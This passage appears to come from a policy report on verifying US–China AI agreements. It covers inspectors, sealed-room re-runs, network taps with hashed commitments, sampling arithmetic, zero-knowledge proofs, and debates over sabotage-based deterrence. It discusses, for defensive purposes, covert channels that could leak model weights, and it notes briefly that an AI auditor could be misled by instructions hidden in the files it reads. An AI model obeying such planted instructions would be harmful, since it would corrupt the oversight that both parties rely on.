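Agreements of this kind can still be strict. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the same 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest, between 54 and 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. These three treaties relied mainly on the parties' own inspectors, even though the scoring gave credit for independent ones. The ranking depends on weights that the researchers chose, but the gap is large. They attribute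 the gap to politics, since both superpowers had the motive and the ability to demand thorough checks.

Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carried out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21% of all mechanisms. They conclude that credibility matters when one state accuses another. This is plausible, since a finding of guilt by the accuser's own officials would convince few other countries. But the data cover what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how well those provisions work in practice. The chemical treaty's challenge procedure has gone unused for decades, so no one has learned whether it works.

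An international inspectorate might also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW normally limits inspectors to seven years of service, which has made it hard to keep specialist skills. In 2024 its members agreed that it could rehire former inspectors. The pay gap matters much less for inspectors who count chips than for those who judge research. A good data-center technician can recognize a dummy server, and probably has less use for a rival's training methods than a machine-learning engineer would.

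The host government also needs to be able to reject inspectors it suspects of spying, but only a limited number, because unlimited rejections might leave nobody qualified. Suppose a treaty body keeps a roster of 60 inspectors from many countries, and the host may reject 15 without giving reasons. If the body draws a team of eight by lot from the remaining 45 before each visit, a single undetected spy among them has an 18% chance of joining the team. The spy's employer also can't know in advance which site the spy will see, so it would be harder to prepare an operation against a particular developer.

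For routine counts under a chip cap between the United States and China, it seems better for each country to send its own inspectors to the other. They would be checking numbers against a declaration, as the missile inspectors did, and each government would believe its own people. Challenge inspections would be more credible if a team drawn by lot from other countries carried them out, with an observer from the accusing side. The observer could report to the embassy during the visit, as the chemical treaty allows, so the accuser would not have to rely entirely on the team's account.

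## Can compliance be checked without revealing secrets?

Inspectors need secret records to check what chips have computed, and nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with warheads. They could check that a warhead is real by measuring the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement might also reveal its design. Researchers have tried to solve this with an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed kind of answer, such as yes or no.

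Similar equipment could in principle check an AI developer's promises while revealing very little. The most detailed designs rely mostly on existing parts, but nobody has built and tested a complete system. These designs are also better suited to checking what a finished model does for its users than to checking how the model was trained.

### A box that neither side trusts

The host has to trust that the information barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that its answer is true. As with other monitoring equipment, neither side can rely on a device the other has built. Building it together doesn't fully solve this, because both sides would still depend on electronic parts they cannot completely examine.

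Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes two attempts to make such equipment simple enough to trust. CIVET analyzes radiation readings from warheads on hardware that both sides can inspect, with software they develop together. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single logical operation. But Cankaya writes that after three decades of work, researchers have not built mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. One reason is that a saboteur can alter a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical impurities in its silicon, which even an electron microscope would have trouble detecting.

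*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that agreements between Washington and Moscow have emphasized dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because warheads are hard to verify without revealing their design. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes tracking warheads with cryptography to complement on-site inspections, not replace them.

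AI work is easier to check than warheads in one respect, because inspectors can repeat it. If a developer says that a model gave a certain answer to a question, a second computer can run the same model on the same question and compare the answers. But the second computer is far more complicated than a radiation detector, and therefore harder to trust.

### Cankaya's design, step by step

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust by having each side use its own computers and check the other's results.

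1. A network tap on the cable into a group of AI servers copies all the traffic in both directions. It turns each batch into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, since changing even one character of the traffic would produce a different code.
2. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the inspecting party. The owner receives the same hashes and keeps the traffic. The hashes serve as cryptographic commitments to that traffic.
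3. At any later time, the inspecting party chooses some hashes at random and demands the matching data.
4. The owner puts the data into a sealed room in its own data center. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one from a third party.
5. Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes, and then re-runs the work to see whether it gives the same output. Software also checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
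6. The clusters compare their conclusions. A result leaves the room only if they agree, and by default it says little more than which hashes passed.

If the owner cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, the owner fails the check. If the re-run gives a different output, the owner may have lied, or there may have been a technical fault. The two sides would then have to investigate, as they would if the three clusters disagreed.

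Re-running the work exactly is hard because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The owner would therefore have to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has used this information to reproduce exactly the output of a model with 4 billion parameters. Some of this information is valuable to rivals, so it would have to stay in the sealed room as well.

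The re-runs also need fast AI chips, which the inspecting party may be unable to make. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer supervise an untrusted fast chip. The small computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the owner reported. A tampered chip could still return a wrong answer, but it could not match the owner's answer without doing the calculation.

### What each side still has to trust

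The design replaces trust in a shared device with trust in each side's own equipment and in the physical security of the building.

| Part of the system | What the owner relies on | What the inspecting party relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and optical parts | Hashes leave only by a fiber it can watch | No traffic goes around the tap |
| Network tap | Its own recalculation of every hash | Its own device, with protection against tampering |
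| Sealed room | Its own cluster, and walls and power lines that leak nothing | Its own cluster, with protection against tampering |
| People on site | Guards and inspectors who watch each other | Cameras or guards that would notice someone changing the equipment |

Both sides have to trust the optical parts, but these are much easier to inspect than chips. In the simplest splitters, the glass cores of two fibers are fused so that light from one also enters the other. Inspectors can examine the joint under a microscope, and it contains no logic to reprogram.

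The tap is the part most likely to worry the owner, since the inspecting party supplies it and it may handle readable traffic. Cankaya wants the tap's circuits fixed so that nobody can load new software onto it. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends out, and the owner recalculates each hash to make sure the tap has added no other information.

A hostile tap might still hide a message in the timing or color of its light signals. The owner can prevent this by passing the hashes through its own relay, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends out fresh light at times the tap does not control. But the relay could change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the inspecting party's equipment. Inside the sealed room, a hostile cluster could also reveal a little information by deliberately giving a wrong result, because the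 resulting disagreement would be a signal. Each such fault could reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

The inspecting party can tolerate much more leakage than the owner can. It wants to stop the owner from secretly getting results out of the owner's AI servers, and Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden channels below about a kilobit a second. At one kilobit a second, sending out a secretly trained 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years. In the sealed room, the inspecting party's own programmable computers handle model weights and customer data, and even a few leaked bits could matter, because one bit is enough to tell a rival whether a site does military work. But the room may need only three racks of equipment, so the owner can guard it much more heavily than the rest of the data center.

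This system reveals less than a human inspector reading logs, but it needs a more permanent foreign presence. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they touch, as well as the inspecting party's own sensors, which detect suspicious radio or sound signals and transmit only an alarm. Both sides would also inspect random samples of the equipment. An owner who dislikes a three-day visit may dislike this even more, although the equipment would serve a narrower purpose than the visitors.

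### Fingerprinting a whole cluster

The earlier paper by Cankaya and colleagues describes a design for a gateway device that handles all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, the device removes places where the owner could hide information. Network messages contain some values that the sender can choose fairly freely, and a cheater could use them as a code, so the device replaces them with random numbers.

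If either side chose these random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them too. The two sides therefore use a procedure similar to flipping a coin over the telephone. Each picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. They then reveal both numbers, and the device combines them. Since each side had to commit before seeing the other's number, neither can control the result.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing comparatively little. Storage would cost more. They consider a cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with each token sent in a message of about 200 bytes:

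100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes a year

That is 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At early 2026 prices, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The inspecting party might need another 200 petabytes for the hashes. These estimates are deliberately high, since they assume one hash for every token, and compressing the data or hashing more of it at once would greatly reduce them. However, they cover only the drives, not electricity, spare copies or security.

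Storing the traffic also creates a new risk, because the owner would have to keep a year of customers' conversations that it might otherwise have deleted, and a thief who broke into the archive could read them. The owner could encrypt the archive but would need to keep the keys for as long as the inspecting party was allowed to ask questions.

Many of the individual parts are already in use. The Frankfurt stock exchange has 60 devices that tap and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 gigabits a second. But nobody has built the complete gateway. The team's software simulation handled only about 39 megabits a second, though it was not meant to be fast. Cankaya's open questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and what traffic crosses the edge of an AI data center. *If you can't trust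 then verify*, a favorable account of the approach, calls it early-stage and says that the remaining work is mostly engineering. That seems fair for the individual parts but is less clear for the whole system, which has to withstand two hostile governments at once.

The largest known gap is in the models' answers. If inspectors tolerate small differences between the original answers and the re-runs, a cheater could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring re-runs to match the original answers exactly would close most of this gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed, which suggests that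 developers could meet this requirement.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that the owner show that a permitted computation would have predicted a randomly chosen output well, instead of having to reproduce the output exactly. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output could contain. This might suit developers who cannot make every calculation repeatable, but the two sides would have to agree on how much unexplained information to accept.

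More basically, a tap at the edge of a cluster records only what goes in and out, not what the chips do in between. This may be enough for customer requests, because the question and the answer both cross the edge. But a training run can go on inside a cluster for months with little outside traffic. Cankaya suggests monitoring training either by treating the whole cluster as one unit or by tapping the internal networks, which carry far more data. Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back, which would show that there was no room left for a hidden model. This could take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. Checking a promise to delay training would therefore take more equipment than checking a promise about how customers use a model.

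### When a hash gives away its contents

Nobody can calculate the original data from a hash, but a rival can guess the data, hash each guess and look for a match. Suppose an owner publishes a hash of the number of chips at a secret military site. The rival could hash every number from one to a million in well under a second and find the one that matches.

The standard protection is to attach a long random number to the data before hashing it. The owner keeps the number secret until it has to open the commitment. If the number is 128 bits long, the rival would have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each guess about the chips. A specialized processor that tried 200 trillion a second would need more than 10¹⁶ years, about a million times the age of the universe. The owner has to store the number as carefully as the record, because it can't open the commitment without the number.

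Network traffic can be just as easy to guess. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000, so a rival could quickly identify any token hashed alone. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized processor could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They note that real messages also contain details the rival may not know, such as exact times. For future message formats that omit these details, the researchers recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing a hundred messages together.

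Those remedies should work for ordinary conversations, which are hard to predict at that length. They may be weaker for routine machine traffic. If a server sends the same status report every minute, a rival can still guess the input even when a hundred reports are hashed together. Identical batches would also produce identical hashes, so the rival could see when the routine changed. A secret random number would protect this traffic too, but the owner would have to feed it into the tap, which would complicate a device whose main advantage is its simplicity.

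### How many records have to be checked?

Inspectors don't have to re-run most of the work, because a small random sample can reveal widespread cheating. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A sample of 300 works about as well for a billion records as for a million, so inspectors do not need to check more records as the data center grows.

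| Records checked | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | Chance of finding one if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Repeated small samples are also likely to detect cheating over time. If 0.1% of the records are false every day and inspectors check 300 a day, they have a 26% chance of finding a false record on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days. Cankaya argues that this favors the inspectors, since a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape detection in every inspection.

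The arithmetic assumes that the inspectors choose records at random after the owner has committed to them, and that they recognize every false record they check. If they recognize only half, checking 300 records when 1% are false gives a 78% chance of finding at least one false record, instead of 95%.

Sampling is much better at finding large violations than small ones. A forbidden training run of 50 million chip-hours would be almost 6% of a year's work on 100,000 chips. If the owner disguised it as permitted work, and each record represented the same amount of computing, a sample of 300 records would almost certainly include part of it. A forbidden experiment that accounted for one record in 100,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of being in that sample, and inspectors would need to check about 300,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling cannot detect work that never produced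 a record, so the taps and guards are as important as the sampling.

Anthropic's 14-day promise would be a good test of this method. The sealed room could re-run 300 of the new model's answers from those two weeks, and software could check whether any helped with capability research. If 1% did, the sample would probably include at least one. But experts might disagree about which answers count as helping. And if the software wrongly flagged 1% of answers, an honest developer would face about three accusations per sample.

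### Which approach is closest to ready?

Baker and colleagues place these methods in a broader plan with six layers of verification. The first uses security features inside AI chips, the second uses network taps, and the third combines sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, with partial re-runs of the work. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. After reviewing the research and interviewing 18 experts, they conclude that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed.

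The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If a violation involved 287 people who each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With only 20 people, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could use a small, carefully watched group, and that AI may reduce the number of people needed. They also suggest limiting interviews to agreed questions, because interviews can reveal secrets.

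Secure processing in chips, usually called confidential computing, is the most widely available technical method. The chip protects data while processing them, then signs a statement about which program it ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on private data without showing the data to each other. Harack thinks this technology is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to resist great powers.

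Past flaws in such chips support that caution. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but usually not those in the hardware itself. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The same chips also do the work and produce the evidence about it, so a hidden flaw could affect both.

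Adding new verification features to chips would take longer. Harack and colleagues expect that it would be several years before enough of the world's AI chips had them, and adding them might require the cooperation of Nvidia and Huawei. The American and Chinese governments would then each depend partly on a company from the other country. Separate devices could be faster, and Harack and colleagues think states might be able to design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the strongest network taps, which would have to monitor all communication between chips and would require new versions of the hardware around them. Cankaya's taps avoid this by sitting at the edge of a group of servers, but they capture less of the communication as a result.

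Taps and commitments still require a place where computers can examine the real data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the inspecting party supplies and runs the computers in an inner room while the inspected party controls the outer room. The inspected party could block radio signals, limit what goes out over the wires and stop anyone from leaving with a storage device.

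Cankaya would rather put a sealed room in each data center, so that secret data never have to travel, even in encrypted form. But each room would have to be guarded, and each is another place where something could go wrong. A single neutral center would be easier to guard, but it would receive every party's most valuable secrets. Local rooms seem safer if there are only a few giant data centers. If there are hundreds of small clusters, a shared center would make more sense, because the parties might not be able to guard a room in each one.

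A zero-knowledge proof might make the sealed room unnecessary. It shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. An owner could commit to its model and then prove, without showing anyone the weights, that this model produced a certain output. The inspector could check the proof without needing its own computers near the secret data.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing the proofs require. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is far too slow to check everything, but checking a sample is more practical. A hundred such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If a day's proofs all succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the work had broken the rules. For a model 100 times larger,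 Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of a cluster of 200,000. This assumes that the computing required keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models.

Zero-knowledge proofs have other limits. Most existing systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which may also be a trade secret. They also work with whole numbers, so reproducing the rounding of AI chips is difficult and probably takes a lot of computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results showing that some computations that rely on an outside source cannot be checked quickly, even when nothing has to be kept secret. A proof that one computation was run as claimed does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need taps or some other way to account for the chips' other work.

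| Approach | Readiness | What could leak | Dependence on chip makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure processing in current chips | Available now, but doubtful against a major state | Whatever the chip handles, if someone breaks its protection | High |
| New verification features in chips | Several years | The same, if the new features have flaws | Very high |
| Taps and a jointly verified data center | Perhaps a few years with serious effort | Anything in the center, if its physical security fails | Lower, since existing chips can do the work under supervision |
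| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working on small models, expensive for large ones | Often the model's architecture | Low |

For a treaty between the United States and China, taps with a jointly verified data center look like the best option for the next few years, because neither country would have to trust the other's chips. Secure processing in existing chips is better suited to audits of a company, which a major state is less likely to attack. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually reveal less than either method, and the same taps and commitments could support them if the proofs come to require little enough computation.

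### Secrets in the answers

A system that reveals only answers can still leak secrets to someone who chooses the questions carefully. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads an organization's private files inside a secure chip environment and answers true-or-false questions about them. The number of questions is limited, so a hostile questioner can extract at most about 80 bits per session. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 200 billion sessions.

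That protects the weights very well but facts much less well. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million, and a single answer could confirm that a site serves the military. The parties would therefore have to limit both the number and the subject of the questions. The auditor can also make mistakes or be misled by instructions hidden in the files. One version of the auditor sends some of the data to an outside AI company, which a rival state would be very unlikely to accept.

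Seeing every question in advance would help the owner, but the inspecting party may have good reason to keep some of them secret. Harack notes that a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that an owner who knows the test can train the model to pass it. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing secret tests but limiting their output to pass or fail and restricting what they can do with the model. Even then, a dishonest inspector could write a test that the model would fail if it had some unrelated feature that interested a rival. Having a third party review the tests would reduce this danger, if both sides trusted it to keep them secret.

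Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that offers a method for measuring and reducing this kind of leakage in six bounded verification tasks. Daley considers it a useful start but does not think it shows that a whole verification system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. Results on separate, limited tasks may not carry over to a system whose answers a state can collect and combine for years.

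The greatest pressure to reveal more would come after a failed check. If technical faults made one in a thousand honest records impossible to reproduce, a sample of 300 would include at least one such record 26% of the time, and the owner would have to explain it. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps that reveal gradually more and end with a finding of error or cheating. Without such an agreement, a hostile inspecting party could use every fault to demand the underlying data, and a cheater could dismiss every violation as a fault.

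## When is opening up worth the risk?

Opening up is probably worth the risk when rivals already know most of what they would see and are likely to respond with restraint. It is probably a mistake when the access would include code or model weights and the rival has no interest in restraint. Even well-designed checks leak some information, so the inspected party has to weigh that loss against the benefit of being believed.

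### The case for staying closed

The argument for secrecy has three premises: rivals would exploit the access, the owner could never undo the loss, and openness would bring little reassurance. The third matters most, because a state might accept a permanent loss of secrets if that ended a dangerous race.

Vaynman and Volpe defend the premise about exploitation in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Because they think inspectors would have to see inside AI systems, they conclude that the security risks "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint. The American eavesdropping in Iraq shows that governments sometimes exploit inspectors' access.

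But "inevitably" is too strong for an inspection that only counts chips. Vaynman and Volpe also propose reducing the exposure through a cartel of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to use distinct hardware, isolated networks or technical watermarks so that outsiders could tell it from civilian AI. An inspection of a civilian site would then reveal less about the armed forces, though it still wouldn't show whether a developer had delayed a civilian training run.

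Some losses from opening up are permanent. An owner can expel inspectors but can't make them forget a research idea. Daley warns that the owner also can't know what future AI will infer from the data inspectors keep. However, many secrets go out of date, and secrecy can also cause permanent losses, such as a war that begins because one side misjudged the other. The risk of permanent loss is therefore a reason to start with small steps, but it doesn't show that secrecy is safer.

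Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the best support for the premise about reassurance. Trachtenberg, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing world order, so American restraint will not make them hold back. His main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide missile defenses. American officials hoped it would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but the greatest Soviet build-up of missiles for attacking military targets came afterward. Trachtenberg doubts that greater transparency would change policy in Moscow or Beijing. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds in Kreps and colleagues that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions, so restraint may not improve a country's reputation much.

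*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) argues that rivals need to expect a benefit from an agreement but don't need to trust each other. The United States signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, while the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements. Even a treaty that one side violates can be useful. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over each other's territory to observe military forces, and the United States relied on information from it when Russia moved against Ukraine in 2014, despite concerns that Russia was violating the treaty.

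The INF Treaty supports both arguments. Trachtenberg points out that Russia eventually violated it and the United States withdrew, but the withdrawal came more than 30 years after the signing. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a treaty will change a rival's goals, but a weaker argument against a narrow exchange that serves goals both sides already have. The ABM Treaty did not limit offensive missiles, so the Soviet build-up does not show that the Soviet Union would have ignored such a limit. China could want to replace the United States as the leading power and still want to avoid a war over AI.

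### What rivals know already

If security at AI labs is already weak, an inspection might reveal little that a capable intelligence service could not already steal, which strengthens the case for opening up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax" and say that well-resourced states can get at the labs' information. Jason Ross Arnold disagrees with them about much else but makes the same complaint in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

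This argument has probably weakened since 2025, because the leading developers have improved their security. It also applies unequally to the United States and China. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, although China's openly released models reveal some of the labs' work. The United States might therefore learn more than China from identical inspections in both countries. China could reasonably ask for something extra in return, such as more visits or access to chips. Egel and Vaynman think the United States should be more willing to consider such unequal deals.

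### Sabotage as deterrence

Secrecy is also dangerous because a rival that cannot see any restraint may assume there is none, and then speed up its own program or attack the other side's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

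Under MAIM, a state that saw a threatening project would start with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Ideally, its rivals would expect sabotage and hold back, so the state would never have to act. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would also give states the leverage to demand inspections. The information from inspections would make a state less likely to attack a data center that only served ordinary customers.

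*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this reasoning is circular. A threat works only if the state making it can tell when its rival has crossed the line. One proposed line is fully automated AI research, which is hard to detect from outside without the inspections that the threat is supposed to produce. The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. In the tabletop exercises its author has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, but neither stopped developing AI. The author says this is a limited sample.

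Arnold worries that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakenly conclude that it was racing ahead, and order an attack. Arnold also worries that they might miss a breakthrough because it came from better algorithms. China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, and counting chips would not have given them much warning.

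In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr would prefer that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, share information about their plans, and make their AI systems harder to destroy.

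Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that with or without MAIM, poor visibility would push states toward early or mistaken attacks. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also see deterrence as a route to cooperation, since states are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason.

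Both sides of this debate agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but they disagree about whether threats would improve it. The critics seem to have the better argument. Threats may sometimes persuade a government to admit inspectors, but they also give it a reason to hide what it wants to protect. Iran, for example, restricted inspections after its nuclear sites were bombed. MIRI's alternative avoids some of the circularity by drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, much of which states could check from outside.

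### Visibility can prevent a strike or help aim it

Giving a rival better visibility reduces the chance of a mistaken attack, but it can make a deliberate one more effective. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

Suppose a rival has a 4% chance of attacking an AI cluster and would destroy 30% of it. The expected loss is 1.2% of the cluster. If inspections halve the chance of an attack but let the attacker destroy 70% of the cluster, the expected loss rises to 1.4%. The owner would be slightly worse off, even though the inspections made an attack less likely.

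Opening up is more likely to be worth the risk if the owner shares information that reduces the motive for an attack without helping an attacker choose a target. For example, proof that a training run has stopped would reassure outsiders. Adding a plan of the site's cooling system would not reassure them further, but it would show an attacker what to hit.

### A break-even test

Opening up pays if:

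r × V > h × C

Here r is the added chance that the rival will also hold back, V is the value of that restraint to the owner, h is the added chance of theft or attack, and C is the harm if either happens. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares similar quantities. It models the decision to speed up AI development as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks.

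The table applies the test to two owners with different beliefs. All the numbers are invented, and the values and costs are in arbitrary units.

| Input | Hopeful owner | Wary owner |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of reciprocal restraint (r) | 10 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Value of that restraint (V) | 100 | 80 |
| Added chance of theft or attack (h) | 1 percentage point | 2 percentage points |
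| Cost of theft or attack (C) | 250 | 300 |
| Expected gain | 10 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss | 2.5 | 6 |
| Answer | Open up | Stay closed |

The added chance of reciprocal restraint decides the answer. If the wary owner raised it from 2 to 10 points and changed nothing else, the expected gain would be 8 and opening up would be worth the risk. If the hopeful owner lowered it to 2 points, the expected gain would fall to 2 and staying closed would be better. Swapping any other single input between the two owners would change neither answer.

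More intrusive access could make the added chance of theft the deciding factor. If giving foreign inspectors an account on the hopeful owner's internal network raised the added chance of theft or attack from 1 percentage point to 5, the expected loss would be 12.5 and the owner should refuse. If inspections made an attack less likely and added little risk of theft, h could be negative, and opening up would be worthwhile even without reciprocal restraint.

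A company and its government can also reach different conclusions when they apply the test. A developer bears much of the harm from a theft but gets only a small share of the benefit if two countries avoid a war. It may therefore refuse an inspection that would be good for its country. A government that wanted the inspection might have to require it or help pay for better security.

None of these inputs is easy to estimate. Security engineers can at least test how far a visitor could get into a network, but nobody can test how Beijing would respond to an American pause. Trachtenberg and the supporters of arms control disagree most about Beijing's response.

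### Who opens up, and in what order?

Reciprocal disclosure is usually better than unilateral disclosure because the owner learns something about its rival even if the rival doesn't change its plans. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues that rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. Regular visits in both directions fit this pattern better than a single exchange of files, which leaves neither side much to withhold. Unilateral disclosure makes most sense for information that is already nearly public, such as the address of a giant data center.

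A country that is behind in AI has more reason to want a warning system than the leader does. Daley points out that if a large lead could bring lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to join, because warning its rivals would weaken its advantage. If neither side expects a short lead to last, both may prefer warning to surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja cite critics of MAIM who put the United States and China only months apart, a gap small enough to make a deal more plausible. But a leader that expects AI to automate research may believe that even a lead of a few months could become permanent.

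The leader also has more to lose from theft. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, Beijing would have little reason to attack, so inspections would prevent few attacks, and China might want them mainly for espionage. According to Mazarr, most reports indicate that Chinese experts don't think their country is approaching a moment of decisive disadvantage. If that is right, American developers should worry more about theft than about a preventive strike, at least for now.

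Reversible steps are valuable because they let the owner learn how the rival will respond before granting full access. Suppose the owner gains 20 from full access if the rival reciprocates and loses 10 if it does not, and there is a 30% chance that the rival reciprocates. Opening everything at once has an expected value of −1, so the owner should refuse. If the owner first takes a small step that loses 1 whatever the rival does, and continues only if the rival reciprocates, the expected value is 5.

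Testing a rival with a small step assumes that its response reveals what it would do later. A clever rival might reciprocate at first to get access to more valuable secrets. Each step should therefore be worth taking even if it is the last. An owner could begin with chip counts at one large commercial site in each country, and allow more visits only after both sides had completed the first ones without trouble.

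### Secure the sites first or inspect them now?

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes a path on which governments tighten requirements for companies' cyber, physical and personnel security before auditors get detailed usage reports and inspect the largest data centers. International inspections would build on these domestic rules. Mazarr also emphasizes protection, as do Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They mainly want to make AI systems resilient enough that attacking them is not worthwhile.

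Scher and Thiergart think simple chip counts could start immediately, and they argue that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes inspections as the most straightforward form of verification, with the strongest precedent. But Scher and Thiergart also list protecting model weights among the projects that have to start early, so the two camps are closer than this suggests.

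Waiting for the highest level of security would take years, while the race continued. That much security could also alarm a rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

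Mueller is less worried, because most protective measures add little offensive power. This is a good reply about protection against theft, since nobody can reasonably object to a developer securing its model weights. It is less reassuring to a rival that fears permanent defeat and counts on being able to stop the project. The owner could reduce this fear by admitting inspectors while it improves its defenses, so the rival can see that the protected chips are not being used to race ahead.

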